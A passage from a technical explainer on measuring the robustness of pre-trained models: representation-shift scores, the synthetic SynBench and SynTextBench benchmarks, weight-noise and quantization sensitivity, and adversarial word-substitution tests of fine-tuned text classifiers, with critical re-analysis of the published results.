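The score is much more precise when the labels stay the same. Nern and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original CIFAR-100 and six altered versions, three with increasing noise and three with increasing blur. As the AS score rose from 0.835 to 1.195, accuracy under attack fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, with only one pair of versions out of order (by 0.3 percentage points).

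How the inputs are prepared also affects the result. The ImageNet model takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, so Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32. When they enlarged them only to 128 by 128, the AS score fell modestly, from 15.7 to 12.7, but accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%. An assessor should therefore prepare the inputs exactly as the application will.

Full fine-tuning changes $g$, so a score for the original $g$ no longer bounds the model's robustness. Nern and colleagues also found no sign that the score predicted robustness after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, training only a linear classifier gave much higher robustness than full fine-tuning for the CIFAR-100 model, but lower robustness for the ImageNet model (15.8% against 38.4%).

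Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may identify cases where fine-tuning preserves more robustness than a linear head. In the table, the linear head did better in the three rows with scores up to 2.11, and fine-tuning did better in the three rows with scores of 2.75 or more. But each group of rows comes from a single model, and the allowed change per pixel was eight times as large for the CIFAR-100 model, so the two models' scores are not on the same scale. With only two models, we can't tell whether the score, the pre-training or the attack explains which method did better.

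### What changes for text

The proofs do not require $\delta$ to be small or continuous, so an assessor can replace the range of image changes with $B(x)$, the set of edits allowed for a text. The AS score then equals the worst-case shift defined earlier, measured by Euclidean distance, and both theorems still hold.

Finding the maximum is a different problem, however, because text edits are discrete. A program can brighten a pixel by 1%, but it can't replace *film* with a word that is 1% different.

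The search used for images works unchanged on the token embeddings at the model's input, because these are continuous. However, a small ball around an embedding may contain no other valid text. Suppose the embedding nearest to that of *film* is 1.0 away, and that of *movie* is 1.2 away. A search within a distance of 0.3 then misses *movie* and tests only inputs that nobody can type. Extending the search to 1.2 would include *movie*, but also a vast region of points that correspond to no token. No ball around the original embeddings includes a typo that splits one token into four, because the typo changes the number of vectors.

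A certified bound over a region of embeddings is valid for text if the region contains the embedding of every allowed substitute. But the region also covers all the points between those embeddings, so it may be far too large for the bound to guarantee any prediction.

Because text is discrete, a program can test every edit in a small set. A 12-word sentence with ten synonyms per word has 120 versions with one word replaced and 6,600 with two replaced. Testing them all gives the exact maximum shift of the representation, so the second theorem provides a guarantee for those edits. If every word can change independently, there are about three trillion versions, and the assessor has to use a search such as HotFlip, with the shift in place of the NLL, which again gives a lower estimate of the maximum.

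An assessor who has run every version could also save all the vectors, multiply them by $W$ once the head exists, and count the changed predictions. This is more accurate than the bound, which assumes each shift points in the most harmful direction. The largest shift per text is useful when the assessor can pass on only one number for each text. The owner of a private task can then compare these numbers with the margins of any linear head, computed from clean representations alone.

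For ordinary base models, few predictions may meet the condition. Both models in the table were trained on adversarial examples, which developers do not usually use to pre-train language models. When Nern and colleagues trained small networks to measure the orientation of simple drawn shapes, the AS score was 2.29 with adversarial training and 23.80 with ordinary training. Language models may not show a gap that large, but an assessor should check how many texts meet the condition before relying on it.

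A low score can also come from a representation that isn't useful, so usefulness has to be checked too. Under a second type of attack on the same shapes, an untrained network scored 1.69 and the normally trained one scored 3.15, so the untrained network looked more stable although it had learned nothing.

### SynBench: two classes with a known best answer

The AS score requires inputs that resemble those of the later task. *SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that uses only synthetic data. The test generates a classification problem whose best possible solution is known from theory, runs the data through a frozen model, and measures how much of that solution the representation preserves. It applies to models with continuous inputs and was tested on image models.

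*What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fuller version, also for image models. Each "image" is random noise, with every pixel value drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The two classes have the same amount of noise, but one is slightly brighter on average. A number $s$ sets how far apart the classes are. The best classifier draws a flat boundary halfway between them, and its accuracy is $\Phi(s)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$. This is 84% for $s = 1$ and 98% for $s = 2$.

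The test measures robustness by the margin, the distance from a correctly classified sample to the boundary. Dividing by the distance from a class's centre to the boundary gives the scaled margin. For the raw data, its average depends only on the accuracy $a$:

$$m(a) = 1 + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(a))}{a\,\Phi^{-1}(a)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The scaled margin is 1.29 at an accuracy of 84% and 1.03 at 98%. Ko and colleagues treat this falling curve as the ideal trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The fall comes from the scaling, though. Without it, the average margin rises from 1.29 to 2.06, because classes that are further apart are both easier to separate and harder to confuse.

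The score compares the representation with this curve:

1. Generate data at 50 levels of difficulty, from $s = 0.1$ to $s = 5$.
2. Run the data through the frozen model, and fit a Gaussian to the representations of each class.
3. Find the best linear classifier for the two fitted Gaussians, and record its accuracy and average scaled margin on new samples.
4. For each accuracy threshold between 70% and 100%, average the margins over all levels, counting a level as zero if its accuracy is below the threshold.
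5. Do the same for the raw data, and divide the area under the representation's curve by the area under the raw data's curve.

A score near 1 means the representation keeps almost all of the ideal solution, and a score of 0 means the classifier never reaches the threshold. With 2,048 samples, a very small vision transformer scored 0.01, a medium-sized one scored 0.33, and a convolutional network (an older design) scored 0.66.

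SynBench's margin is a distance in the representation space, and SynBench does not measure how far a small change to the image can move the representation. A model can therefore have wide margins and still be fragile, if small changes to the image move the representation by more than the margin. The AS score measures the left side of the second theorem's inequality, while SynBench measures something like the right side.

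The results on the synthetic data do not remove this concern. Ko and colleagues attacked linear classifiers on ten image models, whose scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.66. Accuracy under attack was between 49.6% and 55.5% for all ten, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between this accuracy and the score was about −0.1. The attack may have been too strong to separate the models, but there is no sign that models with higher scores were more resistant.

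The evidence from real images is stronger for accuracy than for robustness. For five models, the score's correlation with average accuracy on 27 image tasks was 0.79 with 2,048 synthetic samples and 0.92 with 32,768. Because there were so few models, the 90% confidence interval for the higher figure is wide, from 0.40 to 0.99. With four more models, the correlation was 0.88, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.97. At the largest sample size, the ordinary validation loss of a probe on the same synthetic data predicted the five models' accuracy just as well. For robustness, Ko and colleagues report correlations of 0.74 to 0.84 with resistance to an attack on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging but covers only one dataset.

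The score also ranked two models wrongly on all three tasks that Ko and colleagues examined more closely. It rated a medium-sized vision transformer (0.33) above a large one (0.26), but on CIFAR-10 the large model was more accurate on clean images (98.0% against 95.0%) and under attack (57.0% against 32.1%). When they correlated the noise in neighbouring pixels, which made the synthetic data more like real photographs, the two models tied under the standard classifier, and the large model scored higher under classifiers designed for wider margins. The choice of synthetic data can therefore change the ranking, and choosing it well requires some knowledge of the later task.

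### SynTextBench: the same idea with words

A tokenizer accepts only strings, so random pixel values have no equivalent in text. *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds the two classes from words. Its benchmark, SynTextBench, starts with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive, negative or neutral. The dictionary yields lists of 23,147 positive, 26,440 negative and 154,993 neutral words.

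A program then writes artificial sentences one word at a time. Unless it ends the sentence, it is equally likely to draw a new word or repeat the most recent unpaired word. The words therefore pair up like nested brackets, as in "rich calm calm rich". In a positive sentence, each new word is neutral with probability $p$ and positive otherwise. Negative sentences use negative words instead of positive ones. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 gives 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The sentences have no grammar, which Ko and colleagues accept because they want to test only sentence classification.

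The remaining steps are similar to SynBench's. The program computes a vector for each sentence, rescales the vectors so that each class forms a roughly round cloud, places a flat boundary between the clouds, and records the accuracy and the average scaled margin. The score is the area under the curve of margin against accuracy threshold. Unlike SynBench, the program does not divide this area by an ideal area, because no theory gives the best possible trade-off for these sentences.

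The published algorithm rescales the positive test sentences with a transformation fitted to the positive class and the negative ones with another fitted to the negative class, so it uses each test sentence's label before the classifier has predicted it. This is impossible in a real application, and it may make the classes look easier to separate than they are. Fitting one transformation to both classes would avoid the problem.

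Ko and colleagues tested nine models, all small by current standards. Five were ordinary pre-trained models: two sizes of BERT, two of T5, and RoBERTa. Three were versions of these that researchers had trained further to produce better sentence vectors, and the last was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to rank replies in a conversation. For the comparison with real tasks, they used SentEval, which has seven tests of sentence similarity and seven of classification.

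The highest correlations, 0.93 to 0.96 depending on the number of synthetic sentences, are with *accuracy* on unperturbed text from SentEval. To measure robustness, Ko and colleagues used an attack that replaces words with synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake, and recorded the share of words changed. They did this on five of the classification tasks, then averaged each model's robustness and accuracy ranks. SynTextBench's correlation with this combined ranking was 0.76.

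They do not report a correlation with robustness alone, but their published rankings are enough to calculate one. The table compares SynTextBench with the description length of a probe on a single synthetic dataset.

| Measure on synthetic sentences | Rank correlation with accuracy | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| SynTextBench | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Description length | 0.73 | 0.48 |

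With nine models, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so there may be no relation. Most of the 0.76 therefore comes from accuracy. Although SynTextBench was designed to measure robustness, it did no better on robustness than description length, a score not designed for that purpose.

RoBERTa accounts for much of the weak result. It was the most robust of the nine models (the attack had to change 16.0% of the words on average), but SynTextBench ranked it seventh. Further training for better sentence vectors raised its SynTextBench score from 0.129 to 0.196 but lowered the share of words the attack had to change to 14.6%. A developer who chose between these two versions by score would have picked the more accurate but less robust one.

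## Adding noise to the weights

The tests so far change the text or the vectors a model computes from it, but not the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can destroy general abilities the model had before. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, also changes the weights. An assessor can estimate how much damage such changes may do by adding small random numbers to a base model's weights and measuring how much worse it then predicts ordinary text.

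### The procedure

Weights in different layers can have very different sizes, so the noise has to be scaled to each layer. If $r_\ell$ is the typical size of the weights in layer $\ell$ (their root mean square), the noisy weights are

$$\tilde W_\ell = W_\ell + \gamma\, r_\ell\, Z_\ell$$

where $Z_\ell$ holds independent standard normal numbers and $\gamma$ is the relative noise. With $\gamma$ at 1% and a typical weight of 0.02, each weight changes by about 0.0002.

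1. Compute the NLL of the unchanged model on held-out text.
2. Choose three or four values of $\gamma$. For each, draw noise with five to ten seeds, add each draw to a fresh copy of the original weights, and compute the NLL on the same text.
3. Average the rise in NLL over the seeds, and report how much it varies between them.
4. Repeat this for the other checkpoints with the same texts and the same relative noise. If the checkpoints have the same architecture, using the same $Z_\ell$ for all of them makes the comparison more precise.

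The weights should be in a 32-bit format during the test. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values near 0.02 are spaced about 0.00012 apart, so rounding would cancel most noise much smaller than that.

Here is an invented example with two checkpoints from one training run:

| Relative noise | NLL at 2 trillion tokens | Rise | NLL at 3 trillion tokens | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | | 2.46 | |
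| 0.5% | 2.51 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2.54 | 0.04 | 2.54 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 2.66 | 0.16 | 2.80 | 0.34 |

The later checkpoint's NLL rises about twice as much at every noise level, but it starts lower and only becomes higher than the earlier checkpoint's at 2% noise. A report should therefore give both the rise in NLL and the NLL after adding noise.

Doubling a small noise roughly quadruples the rise. If every weight gets noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the loss is approximately quadratic nearby, the expected rise is

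$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of its diagonal. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, derive this formula and show that it fails for large noise, where the actual loss is substantially higher. A measurement at one tiny noise level therefore can't be extrapolated to large changes.

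Springer and colleagues scale the noise to the size of each layer's weights before pre-training, so its absolute size is the same at every checkpoint. If a layer's weights double in size between two checkpoints, the same noise becomes half as large relative to them. Scaling the noise to the current weights keeps its relative size equal, which is fairer for comparing different models and suits quantization, because rounding steps grow with the weights. Equal absolute noise may suit fine-tuning better, because in Springer and colleagues' small models, fine-tuning at a given learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) moved the model about the same distance however long its pre-training had been. Running both versions shows whether the ranking of the checkpoints depends on this choice.

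### Sensitivity and the length of pre-training

Springer and colleagues pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. At any fixed noise level, perplexity rose more in models pre-trained on more tokens, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Longer pre-training also improved the models without noise, so perplexity after noise first fell and then rose as the number of tokens increased. With larger noise, it began to rise after fewer tokens.

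Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Springer and colleagues then chose the learning rate for each checkpoint that gave the best performance on the new task. For the 30-million-weight model, longer pre-training still eventually worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks. It also eventually worsened performance on the new task for two of the six.

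They saw a similar effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. After instruction tuning on a set of dialogues, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Before instruction tuning, the later checkpoint had been better. Models with 7 billion weights did not show this reversal up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The larger models may not have been trained long enough to show it, or they may not be susceptible.

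Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model, a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $s$ lowers the clean loss by $s^2$. But it also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds $2d\sigma^2 s$ to the loss, where $d$ is the width of the network. The net change is

$$(2d\sigma^2 - s)\,s$$

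With a width of 100 and noise of 0.05, $2d\sigma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 then lowers the noisy loss by 0.24, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in pre-training only weak features are left to learn, so further training raises the noisy loss. This shows one way the effect could arise, but real language models are not linear, so it may have a different cause in them.

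### Is the cause more data or a lower learning rate?

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training, so later checkpoints from one run have both seen more data and trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the OLMo-1B results. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause.

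*Measuring the Robustness of Pre-trained Language Models Before Fine-tuning* tested the sensitivity of five open models by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to every weight and computing how much the next-token probabilities changed. The developers of two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the amount of data were the main cause, sensitivity and this loss should both have grown throughout the constant phase.

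A direct test did not confirm the explanation. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pre-training for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the learning rate falling to zero over the second half. The sensitivity curves were similar, and if anything sensitivity fell slightly. Rofin and colleagues suspect the run was too short or that their different training data affected the result, and they do not claim to have proved causation.

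Experiments that change pre-training give the explanation more support. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The models whose learning rate never fell did better after fine-tuning, even though lowering the rate can produce a better base model. The loss also curved less sharply around their weights. According to Rofin and colleagues, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that controlling this curvature during pre-training reduces the later loss of abilities. Settings other than the learning rate also matter. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights during pre-training led to larger gains from fine-tuning, so a model that was worse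 before fine-tuning could be better afterward.

The small models of Springer and colleagues all finished pre-training at a learning rate of zero, and their sensitivity still grew with the amount of data. But their learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, so the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of more data. An assessor should compare checkpoints from the same stage of the learning-rate schedule where possible.

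### Rounding the weights

The same dispute began earlier over quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the finished weights to fewer bits, and fitted a formula to the rise in loss:

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\; e^{-P/\tau}$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of weights, and $P$ the number of bits per weight after rounding. The fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $\tau$ were about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.59. Doubling the training data therefore multiplies the damage by 1.42, doubling the number of weights multiplies it by 0.79, and removing one bit per weight multiplies it by 5.4. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data, so these factors describe their models, not language models in general.

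Each addition of training data lowers the loss before rounding by less, while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Past some amount of data, further training therefore makes the rounded model worse. With the fitted constants, each extra bit of precision multiplies that amount by about 5.4. At 8 bits, reaching this point would take an unrealistic amount of data. Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at about 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight.

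They repeated the experiment on their smallest model with a learning rate that fell linearly instead of along a cosine curve, and the damage still grew with the amount of data. But both schedules lower the rate gradually over the whole run, so this check could not show whether the falling rate caused this.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tested that possibility in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. With the cosine schedule, their models of 70 and 160 million weights reproduced the earlier result. With a constant learning rate followed by a separate decay phase, the damage grew more slowly with the data in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. They also trained a 160-million-weight model on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at different points. The damage after each decay was about the same regardless of how much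 data the model had seen.

Large open models showed a similar pattern. SmolLM3's 4-bit error rose early in training, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The formula of Kumar and colleagues therefore cannot be relied on to predict the damage in a model trained with a different learning-rate schedule. Training data may still have some effect, since the error of the 160-million-weight model also increased slightly while its learning rate was constant.

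Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of several OLMo 2 training runs produced a model with a lower 3-bit error than any single run. In SmolLM3, mid-training greatly increased the 3-bit error, and later stages reduced it. A result for one checkpoint therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next stage or for a merged model.

An assessor who knows how the developer will compress the model can compress it the same way and measure the loss. Random noise is a rougher substitute, and its size has to match the rounding error. Suppose the largest weight in a group is three times the typical size. Simple 4-bit rounding then has steps of $3/7$, or 0.43 times the typical size, and its error has a standard deviation of about $0.43/\sqrt{12}$, or 12% of the typical size. With 8 bits, the error is about 0.7%. A test at 1% noise can therefore inform an assessor about 8-bit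 rounding but not 4-bit rounding. Methods such as GPTQ, which Kumar and colleagues and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues both used, choose the rounded weights to limit the error in each layer's output, so random noise of the same size would probably do more damage.

### Why fine-tuning is not random noise

Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that lower the loss on a new task, and the loss on general text may curve much more sharply in those directions than on average. For example, suppose a model has a million weights, an average curvature of 1, and a curvature of 1,000 in its most sharply curved direction. Noise of 0.0001 on each weight moves the weights a total distance of 0.1 and raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.0001^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.005$ nats. Moving the weights the same distance in the most sharply curved direction would raise the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times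 1{,}000 = 5$ nats.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for such directions in real language models. Most directions were safe, but a short move in the worst one damaged every ability tested. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't optimized to cause damage, so it will usually do less harm than this worst case. However, a good result under random noise does not guarantee that a particular update is safe.

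The damage also depends on how the developer fine-tunes the model. When Rofin and colleagues compared models with the same training loss on the new data, those fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more general ability. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning significantly reduces this loss of ability. A noise test on the base model doesn't measure the effect of the learning rate or the data mix.

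What the test supports is a forecast that, under the same fine-tuning procedure, the more sensitive of two checkpoints will probably lose more general ability. The evidence is best for checkpoints from a single run. In the small models of Springer and colleagues, noise damage and fine-tuning damage both grew with the amount of data, but two quantities can rise together for different reasons. The simultaneous jump in SmolLM3 is stronger evidence that they are connected. A short trial can check the forecast: Rofin and colleagues found that 500 fine-tuning steps were enough to reveal the difference between early and late checkpoints. (Whether any measurement on a base model predicts *robustness* after fine-tuning is a separate question.)

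### Why the test does not cover typos or adversarial text

A weight-noise test and a typo test have different modifiers, in Freiesleben and Grote's terms. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a text with representation $x$, adding noise $\epsilon$ to the weights changes the score by $\epsilon \cdot x$. A typo that moves the representation to $x'$ changes the score by $w \cdot (x' - x)$. The first change does not depend on $x'$, so weight noise cannot show how far a typo would move the representation.

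For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (1, 0)$, the score is 3. Relative noise of 1% typically changes it by about 0.04, so the classifier looks very stable. If a typo moves the representation to $(0, -1)$, the score becomes −4 and the answer flips. An attacker who searches for the most harmful edit can exploit this weakness no matter how well the classifier withstands noise in its weights.

A noise test on clean text may also barely involve the language model weights that matter most for misspellings. The tokenizer splits a misspelling such as *delihgtful* into fragments, each with its own input embedding. If those fragments seldom occur in the test text, noise in their embeddings hardly changes the measured loss.

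## Adversarial tests of fine-tuned models

Once a developer has fine-tuned a model for a task, an assessor can search for edits to the input that turn its right answers into wrong ones. The results mix the effects of pre-training with those of everything the developer did afterwards, but people often read them as facts about the pre-trained model. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, mentions only BERT in its title, although the BERT models it attacked had already been fine-tuned.

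### The procedure and its two scores

The standard test has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on labelled texts.
2. Run it on held-out texts and select those that it classifies correctly.
3. For each selected text, search for an edit that changes the prediction, within limits meant to preserve the meaning.
4. Report the accuracy under attack, which is the share of *all* test texts that the model still gets right, and the attack success rate, which is the share of the *selected* texts that the search managed to flip.

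Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right, and the search flips 600 of them. Accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, and the attack success rate is 600/900, or 67%. In general,

$$\text{attack success rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 to detect gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on a related dataset (*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*). The earlier training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6%, but it also raised the average success rate of two attacks from 45.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy under attack was almost unchanged, at 40.8% without the earlier training and 41.0% with it. The model with earlier training lost a larger share of its correct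 answers but started with more of them, so a report needs the clean accuracy and at least one of the other two scores.

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements that are close to it in a word-vector space built to keep synonyms together. It rejects any replacement that has a different part of speech or makes the sentence too dissimilar from the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. If no replacement flips the prediction, it keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next word. In the original tests, a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95.6% to 6.8%, a success rate of 93%.

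Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the limits placed on the attack's search. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words in film reviews. A RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% on clean reviews to 40.2% under TextFooler, which could try 50 replacements per word, and to 65.4% under TextBugger, a similar attack that could try only five.

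Even random edits can greatly reduce a model's measured robustness if it has to get every edited version of a text right. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) generated at least 100 edited versions of each text. In one set of results, RoBERTa's accuracy on unedited texts was 95.3%. Random edits at the lightest strength reduced its average accuracy only to 90.1%, but it got every version right for just 35.5% of the texts. With edits guided by the model's own scores, that figure was 66.3%, probably because the guided versions all changed the same few important words and so were less varied. An assessor who wants to measure the worst case should therefore run many random edits alongside a guided search.

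### Attacks that change the meaning

An attack that searches only for a changed prediction will also find edits that change the correct label. BERT-Attack, for example, uses BERT to suggest replacement words. Chen and colleagues show that it changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" in a positive film review. A classifier that predicts "negative" for the edited review is right, but the attack counts as a success. In the same study, annotators judged the output of three attacks and accepted only 25.5% of the examples with words suggested by a language model, 20.0% of those with synonyms and 31.5% of those with typos.

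In the example above, the attack reduced accuracy from 90% to 30%. If only a quarter of the 600 flips are valid, the valid ones bring accuracy down to 75%. This is an upper bound. The true figure could be much lower, because the search stops at its first success and may have missed a valid edit of the same text.

Raman and colleagues found less damage to the meaning in their examples. They gave machine learning students 250 yes-or-no questions about short passages, of which 167 were successful TextFooler attacks and 83 were unedited. The students answered 85% of the unedited questions correctly and 74% of the attacked ones. They suspected tampering in 29% of the attacked examples and 6% of the others. The sample was small, so the 95% interval for the 11-point drop runs from about 1 to 21 points, but most of the attacked questions remained answerable. The tight limit on changed words may explain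 some of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result. The question readers were asked may also explain some of it, because a text can lose some of its meaning and still have the same answer.

The checks described for perturbations of base models are therefore just as necessary here. With AdvGLUE, a benchmark from 2021, researchers don't have to repeat them for each model. Its developers attacked texts from the GLUE collection of language tasks, had people check the results, and published the examples that passed as a fixed test. Models are easy to compare because they are all tested on the same examples. But the edits in a fixed test were found by attacking other models, so a good score doesn't show that a new search against the model being tested would fail.

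### Challenge sets

Another kind of test, the challenge set, uses new examples rather than edited ones, chosen so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, targets models trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence implies the other. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS contains pairs like "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A model that relies on shared words predicts that it does, and scores 50% on HANS as a whole, the same as guessing.

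Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that HANS scores depend on a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples resemble the HANS cases in which all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. Pre-trained models learn from these few examples. When Tu and colleagues removed non-implication examples from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap, most of the pre-trained models did about as badly on HANS as models without pre-training once 6.4% had been removed. Removing the same number of random examples didn't cause this drop. Testing the base model can't show whether the fine-tuning data will contain these counterexamples.

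### One checkpoint, many results

The length of fine-tuning also affects robustness. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of BERT for up to 20 passes and got 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, although ordinary accuracy differed by only half a point.

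Results also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. Over five seeds, the standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 0.1 points on MNLI and 3.4 on HANS. Similarly, when McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times, accuracy on ordinary examples was nearly equal across runs, but HANS scores differed widely. With a standard deviation of 3.4, the gap between two single runs of the *same* checkpoint has a standard deviation of 4.8 points ($3.4\sqrt{2}$). A five-point difference between two checkpoints fine-tuned once each could therefore easily have nothing to do with pre-training.

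Equal scores can also hide differences between runs. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, describe two models that each classify half of the test texts correctly, but opposite halves, so their accuracies are identical even though they disagree on every text. They recommend reporting at least one measure of predictions, such as the share of texts on which two runs disagree, and one of representations, such as CKA between runs. For an attack test, the assessor can count the texts that survive the attack in one run but not the other. The assessor should also report failed runs. When Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate on small datasets, 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed to train properly.

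Training on another dataset before the final one can improve or worsen a model's results on adversarial tests. Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 texts labelled for gender bias, either directly or after one pass through 12,000 texts labelled for political bias or hate speech. They then attacked the models with A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to change.

| Model | Attack success, direct | After political bias | After hate speech |
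|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 25.4% | 19.0% | 33.0% |

Both models started at the same value, but after training on political bias, one was twice as vulnerable as the other. Across all three datasets and two attacks, the extra stage raised the attack success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons for BERT, all 12 for RoBERTa base and 6 of 12 for GPT-2 large. Turbal and colleagues don't report the spread over seeds, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the extra dataset's content from that of the extra training itself, though a further run with 12,000 more texts about gender bias would have helped.

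Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this effect better. Their results for BERT and RoBERTa support this, since the large versions became less vulnerable on average than the base versions did. Turbal and colleagues got mixed results for their largest models. They adapted these models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of the method.

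Fine-tuning tends to change the later layers most, but this pattern also varies between models and tasks. Neerudu and colleagues compared models layer by layer before and after fine-tuning and found that it affected fewer layers in GPT-2 than in BERT but changed the last ones more. Both models changed least on RTE and WNLI, two small datasets that probably gave training less opportunity to move the weights.

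### Replacing the random head

Raman and colleagues changed how the model produces its answer and kept the checkpoint and task the same. In the usual method, the developer adds a randomly initialized head that takes one vector from the last layer as input, then trains the head and the model together. In prompt-based tuning, the developer adds a phrase with a blank to the text, such as "The answer is ___", and trains the whole model to fill in the right word using the word-prediction layer it already has from pre-training.

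Raman and colleagues report that accuracy under attack improved by an average of 8% across five datasets, four attacks and three models. This means percentage points, since the gains in their main RoBERTa results, on three datasets, average 8.1 points. They did not test every model on every dataset and attack, and one of the four attacks misspells words instead of replacing them. Clean accuracy mostly stayed about the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 80.6% with the usual head and 82.0% with prompts, while its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 42.9%.

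They ran several experiments to find the cause. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on BoolQ and on AG News, a dataset for classifying news by topic.

| Version | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Usual head (two layers, random weights) | 28.2% | 42.8% |
| Head without its large random layer | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| Small head trained first, then the whole model | 37.5% | 46.5% |
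| The same, with the large random layer added back | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Prompt, one template | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| Prompt, four templates averaged | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Prompt, four templates, names as answers | 42.1% | 50.3% |

In the second row, removing a layer of 768 by 768 random weights recovers 9 points on BoolQ. Putting such a layer back lowers scores by 2 to 4 points in the fourth row. Raman and colleagues conclude that random weights make the model vulnerable, perhaps because training them distorts the features the model learned in pre-training. The wording of the answers made little difference, since training the model to answer "jack" or "john" worked nearly as well as training it to answer "true" or "false".

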